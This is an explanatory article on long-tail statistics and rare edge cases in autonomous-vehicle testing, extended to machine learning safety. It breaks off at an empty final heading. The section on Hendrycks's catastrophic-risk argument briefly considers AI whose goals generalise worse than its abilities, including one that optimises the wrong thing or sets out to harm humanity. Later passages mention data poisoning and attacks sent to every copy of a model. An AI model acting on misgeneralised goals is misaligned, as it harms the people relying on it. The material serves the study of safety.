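# The long tail of rare edge cases in autonomous driving and machine learning safety

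## Before self-driving cars: heavy-tailed statistics and Anderson's 2004 article

According to the long-tail argument, situations that are each very rare can together be common, so a system that handles ordinary cases well may still fail often. Suppose the roads hold 10,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a mattress sliding off a truck or a police officer waving cars through a red light, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles. The car would meet one kind or another every 10,000 miles on average, which is about a year of ordinary driving, even though a person could drive for a lifetime without meeting any particular kind.

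Engineers call such a situation an edge case, meaning one so unusual that a system has had little or no training or testing on it. They call the whole collection of edge cases the long tail, a term from outside engineering. Statisticians were studying long-tailed frequency distributions by the 1940s, and the term was familiar in insurance and finance long before the internet. In 2003 Clay Shirky, who wrote about the internet, applied it to the millions of weblogs with only a few links each. In 2004 the journalist Chris Anderson made it famous with an article about selling books and music.

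The example above assumes 10,000 kinds of situation and a rate at which each occurs. With other assumptions, the rare kinds add up to almost nothing.

### Heavy tails, power laws and Zipf's law

In a heavy-tailed probability distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. The distribution of a quantity X has a heavy right tail if, for every positive number t, the product e^(tx) · P(X > x) has no upper limit as x increases, where P(X > x) is the probability that X exceeds x.

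A comparison makes this concrete. Under the exponential distribution P(X > x) = e^(−x), values above 20 are about 22,000 times rarer than values above 10. A power law has the form

P(X > x) = C / x^α

for large x, where C and α are positive constants. Doubling x always divides the probability by 2^α, wherever one starts. With α = 2, values above 20 are only four times rarer than values above 10. Every power law is heavy-tailed, but the reverse does not hold: the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, falls faster than any power law and still more slowly than any exponential.

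Zipf's law is a power law about ranks. Sort the items in a collection from the most frequent to the least. The frequency of the item at rank r is then proportional to 1/r^s, and in a collection of N items its share of the total is

f(r) = (1/r^s) / (1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … + 1/N^s).

The law is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, although the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup had investigated the same regularity earlier. Its best-known example is word frequency in a text, where s is close to 1, so the most common word appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third.

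In a catalogue of a million items with s = 1, the sum in the denominator is about 14.39, and its first thousand terms add up to about 7.49. The thousand most popular items therefore account for 52% of demand and the other 999,000 for 48%, though none of those others has a share above 0.007%. If s = 2, the sum is about 1.645, and the share outside the top thousand falls to about 0.06%.

| Exponent s | Share of the top item (1 million items) | Share outside the top 1,000 (1 million items) | Share outside the top 1,000 (1 billion items) |
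|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 48.0% | 64.9% |
| 1.5 | 38.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Whether rare things are collectively common therefore depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. The last column matters most for driving, because nobody knows how many kinds of road situation there are. When s is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit as items are added, and the share outside any fixed stock approaches 100%. When s is above 1, the sum converges, and that share stays below a fixed ceiling however many items are added. A tester who had covered the thousand most common situations would have covered about half of all encounters if s = 1 and there were a million kinds, but 99.94% if s = 2.

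The heavy tail of sales in Zipf's catalogue consists of the hits, not the obscure items that make up the long tail. If the item at rank r sells c/r^s copies, then the number of items selling more than x copies is about (c/x)^(1/s), which is a power law with α = 1/s. Raising s from 1 to 2 lowers α from 1 to ½. This makes the distribution of sales per item *more* heavy-tailed but leaves almost no sales in the long tail. Evidence that a quantity is heavy-tailed therefore does not establish that its rare kinds add up to a substantial total. Philip Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety, later argued from a heavy tail of surprises on the road, and his conclusion also depends on the rare kinds adding up in this way.

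### Shelf space, the jukebox and Amazon

Anderson began his argument in *The Long Tail*, published in the October 2004 issue of Wired, the magazine he edited, with the rent on shelf space. A record shop needed to sell about two copies of a CD a year to pay for the half inch of shelf it took up. A cinema needed some 1,500 people over two weeks to justify a screen. Those customers also had to live nearby. The Hindi film *Lagaan* opened on two American screens, although an estimated 1.7 million Indians lived in the United States, because too few of them lived near any one cinema. An online shop can reach scattered buyers everywhere, and listing a slow seller costs it hardly more than listing a hit, so each sale of an obscure title earns the same margin as a sale of a hit.

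The article relied mainly on two figures. The first came from Robbie Vann-Adibé, head of Ecast, a company whose digital jukeboxes offered bars more than 150,000 tracks. He liked to ask visitors what percentage of the top 10,000 titles in any online media store would sell or rent at least once a month. Most people guessed 20%, but his answer was 99%. Anderson's 2006 book gives a slightly different version. As Cone retold it in *Chris Anderson*, 98% of 10,000 albums had at least one track played in a quarter.

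This is weaker evidence than it looks. The jukebox figure counts a title that sells once a month the same as one that sells a million times, so it cannot show whether obscure titles account for many sales. The share of titles played also fell as catalogues grew. *It May Be a Long Time Before the Long Tail Is Wagging* (Gomez, 2006), a Wall Street Journal column, reported that the share of Ecast's catalogue that nobody played in a quarter had risen from 2% to 12%. At Rhapsody, a music streaming service with 1.1 million songs, 22% went unplayed in a month.

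The average Barnes & Noble bookshop carried 130,000 titles, and Anderson wrote that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000 titles. He inferred that the market for books might be twice as large as it appeared.

In *The beginner's guide to critiquing the Long Tail*, Anderson (2007) agreed with his critics that the 57% figure was too high. He explained that the MIT research behind it seemed to have undercounted best sellers. His revised figure was 25%, which he had used in the book and for more than two years before this reply. A quarter of sales is still a lot of books, but it makes the market a third larger than the shops' stock would suggest, rather than double.

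The economists Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith found that estimates of Amazon's tail can easily go wrong. Amazon did not publish its sales, so they fitted a curve to a sample of known sales and sales ranks, then added up the area under it. In their earlier work, they fitted a single power law and estimated that books ranked below the top 100,000 made up 39% of sales in 2000. For *A Longer Tail?* (2009), they used ten weeks of data on 1,598 titles from one large publisher, including books ranked beyond one million, which the older sample had lacked. They let the curve's slope vary with rank and kept the weeks in which a book sold nothing, which the old method had excluded. Their coefficients imply an exponent of about 0.78 for the better-selling books and about 1.7 beyond rank 450,000. They estimated the tail at 36.7% of sales, whereas the old method would have given 82.57% from the same 2008 data.

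A straight line fitted mostly to common items more than doubled the apparent weight of the rare ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could correct the error because they had sales records for items far down the list. The same error can occur in any field where people know the head of a distribution well and extrapolate the rest.

### Elberse's objection and the question of where to cut

Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School made the best-known challenge to Anderson's argument in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008). She examined three months of Rhapsody's records from 2006, covering more than 60,000 subscribers and 32 million plays. The top 10% of tracks accounted for 78% of plays, and the top 1% for 32%. At Quickflix, an Australian service that rented DVDs by post, the top 10% of titles accounted for 48% of rentals.

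She and her colleague Felix Oberholzer-Gee also followed weekly American home-video sales from 2000 to 2005, using a sample of nearly 5,500 titles. The number of titles that sold only a few copies in a given week almost doubled, but the number that sold none quadrupled. The number of best-selling titles that made up the top tenth of weekly sales fell by more than half. She concluded that the tail was getting "much longer and flatter" rather than fatter, and that companies would do better to keep investing in hits.

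Anderson accepted Elberse's data but disputed where she divided the head from the tail. SmoothSpan Blog's *Anderson/Elberse Long Tail Debate Reveals a Lot of Internet Subtleties* (2008) reproduces his answer. He defined the head as whatever the largest physical retailer stocks and the tail as everything else. One percent of a million tracks is 10,000, which Elberse had equated with the music stock of a typical Wal-Mart. Under Anderson's definition, her data gave a head of 32% and a tail of 68%.

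He had already explained his dislike of percentages in a reply to the Wall Street Journal column. Anderson (2006), in *The Backlash, Chapter 1*, imagined a shop with 1,000 items, of which the top 100 account for half the sales. The shop then adds 99,000 more items. The top 100 now account for only a quarter of the sales, and the next 900 account for another quarter. Demand has spread out, since half the sales now come from 1,000 items instead of 100. In percentage terms, though, it seems to have become more concentrated, because half the sales now come from 1% of the catalogue instead of 10%.

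He is right about the arithmetic, but his cutoff between head and tail varied in practice. According to Wally Boston's *Dialogue Regarding The Long Tail*, Elberse answered that his definitions of head and tail were inconsistent, and the record partly supports her. Anderson's book had put Wal-Mart's stock at 50,000 tracks, not 10,000. With a 50,000-track head, the tail's share in Elberse's Rhapsody data would be between 22% and 68%. In 2006 Anderson gave the tail's share at Rhapsody, Netflix and Amazon as 21% to 40%, and said his book did not claim that the tail outsold the head anywhere, although his 2004 article had made that claim about Amazon.

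Much of the dispute was about business strategy, which has no bearing on cars. Elberse wanted to know whether anyone could make money from obscure titles, and her figures do little to undermine Anderson's claim that those titles add up to a significant total. Defining the tail as whatever falls outside a fixed stock is also the approach that suits driving, where the stock is the set of situations a system has learned to handle and the question is how many encounters fall outside it. *Has “The Long Tail” been refuted?* (2008), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, did not side with Elberse, partly because new genres, such as blogs, keep joining the list. Neither side's percentages capture this growth, which also happens on roads as new kinds of object appear.

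### Three meanings of "tail"

Anderson's article is about many rare kinds of event, in his case sales of many slow-selling products. Each kind is measured by how often it occurs, and only their total matters. A shop would never notice the loss of any one of these products.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, popularised a very different idea in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. A Black Swan is an event outside past experience that has an extreme effect. Here the tail measures how *large* an event is, and one event can outweigh all the others combined. For the heavy-tailed distributions in common use, when the sum of many independent losses is enormous, the most likely reason is that one loss was enormous, not that all were somewhat bad. Under a power law with α of 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. Heavy-tailed losses alone do not make a Black Swan, though. A great earthquake on a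 well-studied fault may be ruinous, but people can anticipate it from past experience. In driving, a thousand different minor scrapes would belong to Anderson's tail, while a software fault that made every car in a fleet accelerate at the same moment would be closer to Taleb's.

Machine learning adds a meaning that depends on a model's training data as well as the world. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike that data. Snow is common in Minneapolis, yet it is out-of-distribution for a system trained only in a desert city. An event that is very rare on the road can be common in the training data if engineers simulate it a thousand times. The strange stop signs that Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors used as examples in 2021 are rare in both the world and the data, which makes it easy to confuse being rare with being out-of-distribution.

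The argument about self-driving cars does connect them. Its premise is Anderson's tail, from which it follows that the training data must contain few or no examples of most rare situations, and that the car will therefore handle them badly. The bookshop example does not support that last step, because a car that has never encountered a mattress in the road may still brake for one, whereas a shop cannot sell a title it does not stock.

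## 2016 to 2024: why test miles reveal little about rare dangers

The obvious way to learn whether a car copes with mattresses, or anything else missing from its training, is to drive it a long way and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the car would have to go.

### The mileage behind a safe record

In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car has a small chance F of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n, which is very nearly e^(−Fn). To be 95% confident that F is no higher than the human rate, testers need enough miles that a car with exactly that rate would get through without a death only 5% of the time:

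n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's 55 test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

A car exactly as safe as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time, and a car twice as safe would still fail about 78% of the time. Since even a good car will eventually be in a fatal crash, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles are needed when such crashes occur during testing.

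| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on humans, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

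If an autonomous car were only 5% better than human drivers, demonstrating this would take 215 billion miles. Crashes are about 174 times as common as deaths, so testing can establish a fleet's crash rate long before its death rate, but a low crash rate does not necessarily mean a low death rate.

A larger fleet of 10,000 cars, driving at the same speed, would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But as RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) pointed out, it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the cars are already on the road. In that case, the evidence needed to justify deploying the cars would come only after they were deployed.

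The calculation also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) called the RAND paper dated because every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles driven before it. Another contributor objected that nobody builds a car without taking precautions first, so test miles should be judged by how much they add to the confidence those precautions already justify. Starting from that confidence can reduce the mileage required, but only if the evidence behind it is good.

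Companies testing in California report a more frequent event, the disengagement, in which a vehicle exits autonomous mode, often because the human supervisor has taken over. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis that found improvement at some manufacturers, but warns that a disengagement count misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) rejects the disengagement rate as a safety indicator, partly because supervisors sometimes step in needlessly and sometimes fail to step in. Even in a perfect count, the most common problems would make up most of the total.

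### Koopman's two cars

The RAND calculation uses only the total rate of fatal failures, whatever their kind, so it does not depend on a long tail. But testing is also meant to find faults so that engineers can fix them, and for that purpose the number of kinds of failure matters a great deal.

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, uses two imaginary cars to show why test miles reveal little about rare dangers. Koopman calls an unsafe situation that the designers had not foreseen a "surprise," and each car meets an average of one per million miles. Each is tested for a billion miles, which he estimated to be about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once per 100 million miles on average, while the second faces 100,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 billion miles.

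The first car encounters every kind of surprise about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second encounters only 1% of its kinds, and fixing those reduces its rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

Koopman's slides give no working, so the derivation here is the author's own calculation. Suppose that a kind of surprise arises at random at a rate of r per mile, and that one sighting is enough for a perfect fix. After T miles, the chance that the kind has not yet appeared is e^(−rT). The expected rate of surprises that remains is therefore the sum, over all kinds, of

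r × e^(−rT).

For the first car, rT is 10, and the sum is 100 × 10⁻⁸ × e^(−10) = 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per mile, or one surprise in 22 billion miles. For the second, rT is 0.01, and the sum is 100,000 × 10⁻¹¹ × e^(−0.01) = 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, or one in 1.01 million miles. Halving the second car's rate would take another 69 billion test miles.

Some real surprises would be rarer than others. If their frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent s above 1, and the number of kinds were unlimited, the same sum would eventually fall in proportion to 1/T^(1 − 1/s). Halving the remaining rate would then take four times the miles if s = 2, eight times if s = 1.5, and about 2,000 times if s = 1.1. Find-and-fix testing can therefore range from slow to hopeless depending on s, and nobody knew its value in 2018.

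These calculations are optimistic because they assume that fixes work and that surprises occur independently. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) questioned both assumptions. A fix can introduce a new fault. Surprises can also occur together, as when the clocks change, a blizzard hits a city, or Halloween fills the streets with pedestrians in costumes unlike anything in the training data. A whole fleet could then encounter the same fault before anyone had time to fix it.

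### Telling the two cars apart

Both cars meet about 1,000 surprises in their billion miles, so to distinguish them we need to record which surprises each car met, not just how many. The statistician I. J. Good published a useful method in 1953, the Good-Turing estimate, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. Dividing by miles driven instead gives an estimate of how many new kinds will turn up per mile.

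The sum above explains why it works. The chance of meeting a kind exactly once in T miles is rT × e^(−rT). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by T gives the sum of r × e^(−rT), which is the rate of surprises still to come. Testers don't need to know how many kinds exist or how rare each one is.

| After a billion miles (expected values) | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | 1,000 | 1,000 |
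| Different kinds met | 100 | 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |
| Good-Turing estimate of new kinds per million miles | 0.00005 | 0.99 |

The difference would be visible well before the end. After 100 million miles, each car would have met about 100 surprises. Around 37 of the first car's surprises would be of a kind seen only once, compared with nearly all of the second car's. The method works only if testers keep logging a kind of situation after they have fixed the car's response to it. Otherwise, every kind appears in the log just once, and even the first car looks as bad as the second.

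Regulators and engineers already want a number like this. The international standard SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality") deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard involves assessing whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to dangerous behaviour is small enough, and it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

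Deciding which events count as the same kind is harder than the arithmetic. A mattress and a sofa in the road might be one kind of surprise or two, and finer divisions produce more one-offs. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem in drone recordings of German motorways. The team used software to sort the traffic into categories, then calculated how many scenarios a dataset needs for 95% confidence that it includes every category more frequent than one in 1,000. The answer was 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories and 29,986 with 128. Their training set held 9,841, which was ample for 64 categories but far too few for 128. The figures are approximate because the team could run only a fraction of the simulations their formula required.

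In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the Good-Turing idea from situations never seen to situations seen too rarely for a model to learn. They tested it on data from wearable motion sensors and from 275 hospital admissions. In both, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. That figure also depends on how finely the states are divided. In one motion dataset, adding sensor tilt and intensity of movement to the type of activity raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78. They did not test the method on driving.

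### The missing measurement

Koopman hypothesized the heavy tail but did not measure it. His slide is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The abstract of his June 2018 position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, says only that a heavy tail of surprises "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) still introduced the point with "if". The two-car example shows that the number of kinds of surprise matters, but it doesn't show which car is more like a real one.

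Later writers have often treated the heavy tail as a fact rather than an open question. *Dash2Sim* (2026) describes driving scenarios as heavy-tailed because each additional hour of driving brings mostly common ones, but that would also be true of Koopman's first car.

Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google's project, came closest to measuring how rare difficult situations are. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for situations such as animals or furniture in the road and complicated construction zones. Their software flagged 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,000.

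This figure gives the size of the tail under one definition, but not how many kinds of situation it contains. The search used rules for ten named groups of situations plus one for everything else, and rules written in advance are poor at finding what nobody has foreseen. These roughly 2,000 miles were also not surprises in Koopman's sense, since a car may handle a difficult construction zone well. To choose between his two cars, we would need to know how many of the situations had no precedent in earlier logs, and how fast that number fell as the miles accumulated.

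### The curse of rarity

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, two engineers then at the University of Michigan, thought that talk of a long tail obscured the real difficulty. In a 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, they complained that the phrase had no clear definition. They attributed the difficulty instead to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous number of variables that describe a road. In the published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), they went further and wrote that whether the distribution has a long tail is not essential.

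The number of possible driving scenes grows exponentially with the number of features that vary. If ten features, such as the weather, the light and the speed of the car ahead, can each take ten values, there are ten billion combinations. No driving log covers them all, and only a tiny fraction are dangerous.

The rarity of dangerous events leaves training, as well as testing, short of useful examples. A neural network learns from a batch of examples by computing the small change to its parameters that would improve its output on each one, then averaging these changes into what is called the gradient. Suppose that one example in a million is critical to safety. In batches of 1,000, about 999 of every 1,000 batches contain no critical example, and in the remaining one the useful signal is averaged with 999 ordinary examples. Liu and Feng proved that if the ordinary examples contribute only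 noise, and are as noisy as the critical ones, then the variance of the gradient is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if only the critical examples counted, where ρ is the critical share. At one in a million, the variance is at least a million times greater. They describe this growth as exponential, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. In terms of ρ itself, making critical examples ten times rarer raises the minimum variance tenfold.

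They expect the second condition to hold mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. A network that has mastered ordinary driving should get smaller corrections from ordinary examples, and so less noise, which makes a factor of a million a poor guide to the later stages. But critical examples remain scarce. According to Liu and Feng, dangerous objects in driving data can be outnumbered by more than a million to one, while the standard remedies for unbalanced data handle ratios below about a thousand to one. The shortage grows as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

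The preprint also compared a human crash rate of 1.9 per million miles with a disengagement rate of 20 per million miles for the best autonomous car, and concluded that the car was more than ten times less safe. The comparison was weak because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. The published version omitted it.

Liu and Feng are right that the shape of the tail does not matter for proving that a car is safe or for the noise in training, because both depend on how rare dangerous events are in total. The shape does matter for finding and fixing faults, since Koopman's two cars have the same total rate of dangerous events but opposite prospects for fixing them. Liu and Feng suggest one way around both problems, a model that generalises. People learn to drive in less than about 100 hours, without seeing most of what they will later have to deal with.

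### Making rare events common

Engineers can use a simulator to make dangerous events more frequent than they are on the road, but simply simulating random traffic and counting crashes does not help much. Estimating a probability p to within a relative error ε this way takes about 1/(pε²) runs, or 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million event and an error of 10%.

Importance sampling is a way around this. The simulator draws its traffic from a distorted distribution in which dangerous behaviour is common, then corrects for the distortion. If it makes a certain sequence of events 100 times likelier than it is in reality, each crash that results counts as one hundredth of a crash. In general, each dangerous run x gets the weight

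p₀(x) / p_θ(x),

where p₀ is the probability of x in normal traffic and p_θ its probability in the distorted version. The average over all runs, with safe runs counting as zero, is then an unbiased estimate of the true probability.

The difficulty is choosing the distortion. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) automated that choice. The software under test drove one of six vehicles on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, about two kilometres long. The other five imitated human drivers recorded on the same road. After each round of simulations, the program selected the runs in which vehicles came closest to colliding and shifted the distribution towards them. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive sampling, which reduces the number of simulations needed, but only by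 a small amount for events that happen once in 100 million miles.

The gain is hard to increase because a long drive involves many choices whose weights multiply. If a sampler makes each of 100 independent choices just 10% likelier, the run's weight is about 1/14,000. A few runs with unusually large weights can then outweigh all the others. Liu and Feng therefore argued that most tests of this type could handle only simple scenes.

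Their own answer, published in Nature in 2023, was dense deep reinforcement learning, which trains the surrounding vehicles to make hostile manoeuvres when these are most informative. Most of a simulated drive is uneventful and adds only noise to the training, so the method learns only from safety-critical states. Liu and Feng reported that this greatly reduced the variance of the gradient. The improvement applies to testing, where a simulator can label the critical moments. They acknowledged that such moments are generally hard to identify and that the right definition varies by task.

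### What the simulator cannot generate

Neither method can find a danger that its simulator cannot produce. On the simulated stretch of Interstate 80, every vehicle started within 3.6 degrees of facing forward, at 10 to 20 metres per second. A car coming the wrong way at the start therefore had a probability of zero, which reweighting cannot raise. The traffic model also could not produce a dropped mattress. Koopman had objected in his slides that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". O'Kelly and colleagues accepted a version of this objection, writing that their crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate the distribution of normal traffic.

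That estimate can be badly wrong even for ordinary manoeuvres. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, used data from the United States, Europe and China to examine how far the acceleration of real vehicles departs from what a model predicts. Many simulators assume that these departures follow a bell curve. On average, departures of more than five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as the bell curve implied. A power law came within about 12% of the observed frequency, and a simulator using it produced realistic crash rates without later correction. This heavy tail was measured in the *size* of one kind of event, such as hard braking, so it does not show that Koopman's many kinds of surprise exist.

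Other recent work tries to widen the range of events a simulator can contain. *TeraSim* (2025) generates sequences of several unlikely events in continuous traffic and adapts to the car under test, so it can expose failures that its makers had not predicted. Those failures still arise from road users and behaviours that somebody programmed or recorded. *Dash2Sim* turns ordinary dashcam videos into interactive simulations. Its benchmark focuses on roadworks, where temporary lanes contradict the map and a worker's hand signals may overrule the signs. The videos can include scenes that no engineer would have invented, but only if a camera was there to record them.

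## From 2021: the long tail as a problem for machine learning safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) extended the long-tail argument from cars to AI in general. It sorted open problems in ML safety into four groups: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering systems towards the right goals) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in systems' surroundings). The first problem under robustness concerned rare events, with the self-driving car as its main example.

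### From stop signs to AI in general

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their argument with the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements, creating a feedback loop that erased a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that computer systems can cause long-tail events as well as be harmed by them.

Their next example was stop signs, which may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel. A car should sometimes ignore a stop sign, such as when it is on a shirt, the side of a bus, an open gate or a raised toll-booth arm, or when a traffic officer is holding it upside down. Each case is rare, but a mistake can kill someone. They added that models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still could not cope with rare road situations. They based this on a public presentation by Tesla, so the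 claim describes one company's system in one year.

From this they inferred that roads are only "a preview" of a harder problem, because future systems will operate in broader and more connected environments, where additional feedback loops will produce more extreme events. They argued that matching human robustness would not be enough, since people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19.

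The stop signs are an example of Anderson's long tail of many rare kinds, whereas the Flash Crash was closer to one of Taleb's Black Swans. An appendix to the paper defines long tails as hazards from "unusual or extreme events", which covers both. But evidence that cars struggle with odd stop signs does not support the forecast of more *extreme* events, which depends on the claim about feedback loops. The evidence for that claim comes from finance.

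Hendrycks and colleagues wanted benchmarks hard enough to show where a system fails, including simulated data that imitates the structure of real rare events. They also wanted to study cases where a system competently does the wrong thing, such as a digital assistant that books a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. They suggested seeking out highly unusual data for training. Since nobody can anticipate every situation, they also proposed that models adapt after deployment, with some defence against people who feed them poisoned data.

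The paper treats attackers as a separate problem from chance events such as an odd stop sign, because an attacker searches for an input that will make the system fail. For example, an attacker may alter a malicious program until a detector lets it through. The two problems overlap, and the paper suggests that preparing a system for the worst an attacker could do may also prepare it for unusual events that happen by chance.

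### Hendrycks on catastrophic risk

The paper only hinted at risks to humanity's survival. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that he and his co-authors had avoided terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so as not to alienate mainstream researchers.

There he argued that rare events could lead to catastrophe because it is hard to be safe without being highly reliable, and AI might surpass people in important respects before it becomes reliable. His example was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that beginners use to practise machine learning. Models had long been able to recognise typical digits, but he knew of none that was reliable on atypical ones. He wrote that a powerful system that became unreliable in a novel situation might "start heavily optimizing the wrong thing". In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author added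 that higher accuracy on familiar data does not necessarily make a model robust.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, gave a reason to doubt this link. The commenter argued that destroying humanity by mistake is very hard, so the danger comes from an AI that is trying to do it. Such an AI would have to generalise very well, because it would have no past examples to learn from. An AI that generalises that well should also be good at handling rare situations.

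The commenter also raised the obvious counterargument that an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations while its goals did not. The flight-booking assistant is a harmless example of this. Hendrycks's case therefore depends on goals carrying over less reliably than abilities, and driving data cannot establish that.

### A billion corner cases

The LessWrong post tries to explain why fixing problems one at a time does not work. Its first example is a fire insurer that faces claims of around N million dollars every N^1.5 months. The author concludes that the insurer's expected loss is infinite, even after it has learned to prevent the smaller fires. But if the figures mean claims of *at least* N million dollars, α is 1.5 and the average loss is finite. Commenters pointed out that an insurer cannot owe more than the total of its policies. The author accepted that most losses have a limit,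 with threats to humanity's survival as the main exception, and attributed the difficulty instead to large numbers of unrelated rare events.

In the second example, a car has 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new kind of problem. The author counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where something could go wrong. Counting each set of six different subsystems once gives about 1.2 billion, still far too many to fix individually. If 30% of a project's problems were of this kind, engineers could work for millions of hours without noticeably reducing their number.

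A commenter replied that having many possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". As in Zipf's catalogue, a billion rare kinds can make up most of the total or almost none of it, depending on the exponent s. High-dimensional settings do have an enormous number of corner cases, but the conclusion depends on the 30% figure, which was an assumption.

Recent driving research gives some support to the claim that patching one problem does not fix the next. *CLAP* (2026) reports that the explosion of combinations Liu and Feng described occurs even within one category of rare event. Repeatedly retraining a model on unusual cases can also make it forget what it had already learned.

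Another commenter observed that large technology companies build complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. The author replied that this works because their bugs rarely kill anyone, and contrasted them with Knight Capital, a trading firm where someone in 2012 accidentally connected the real market to a program that generated random test orders. The resulting 45 minutes of trading ruined the company. The two nearly agreed that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below a certain level, and that whether testing can get it there depends on the field. The question for driverless cars is then how low the rate must go, since nobody needs to eliminate every corner case.

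### Failures that happen together or on purpose

Most failures on the road are separate. A mattress on a motorway affects only the few cars that reach it, so it makes sense to measure safety in failures per mile. This works less well for an AI model with millions of copies in use. Suppose each of a million copies has a one-in-a-million chance of a certain failure on any given day. The average is one failure a day, whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, there will rarely be more than four in a day. If they all have the same cause, nothing will happen for about 2,700 years on average and then every copy will fail at once, so counting past failures would give almost no warning.

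Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking at random among the wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

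Copies of a single model add little to one another. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a ρ of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth 1.4 independent forecasters. Under this formula, even a million copies would be worth fewer than 1.5.

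Some of this agreement may simply reflect how hard the questions are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will both tend to fail on hard questions. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing only wrong answers, although unrelated models could still choose the same wrong answer if it is a tempting one. All these results come from quizzes and forecasts, so they show that models share weaknesses but not how often those weaknesses would cause simultaneous accidents.

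Deliberate attacks further weaken the analogy with roads. An input that would occur naturally once in a trillion uses becomes common when someone discovers it and sends it to every copy of a system, so the danger depends little on how often such inputs occur naturally. AI in general may well be harder to make safe than cars, as Hendrycks and colleagues predicted, but shared faults and deliberate attacks are better reasons to think so than the number of rare cases.

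### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

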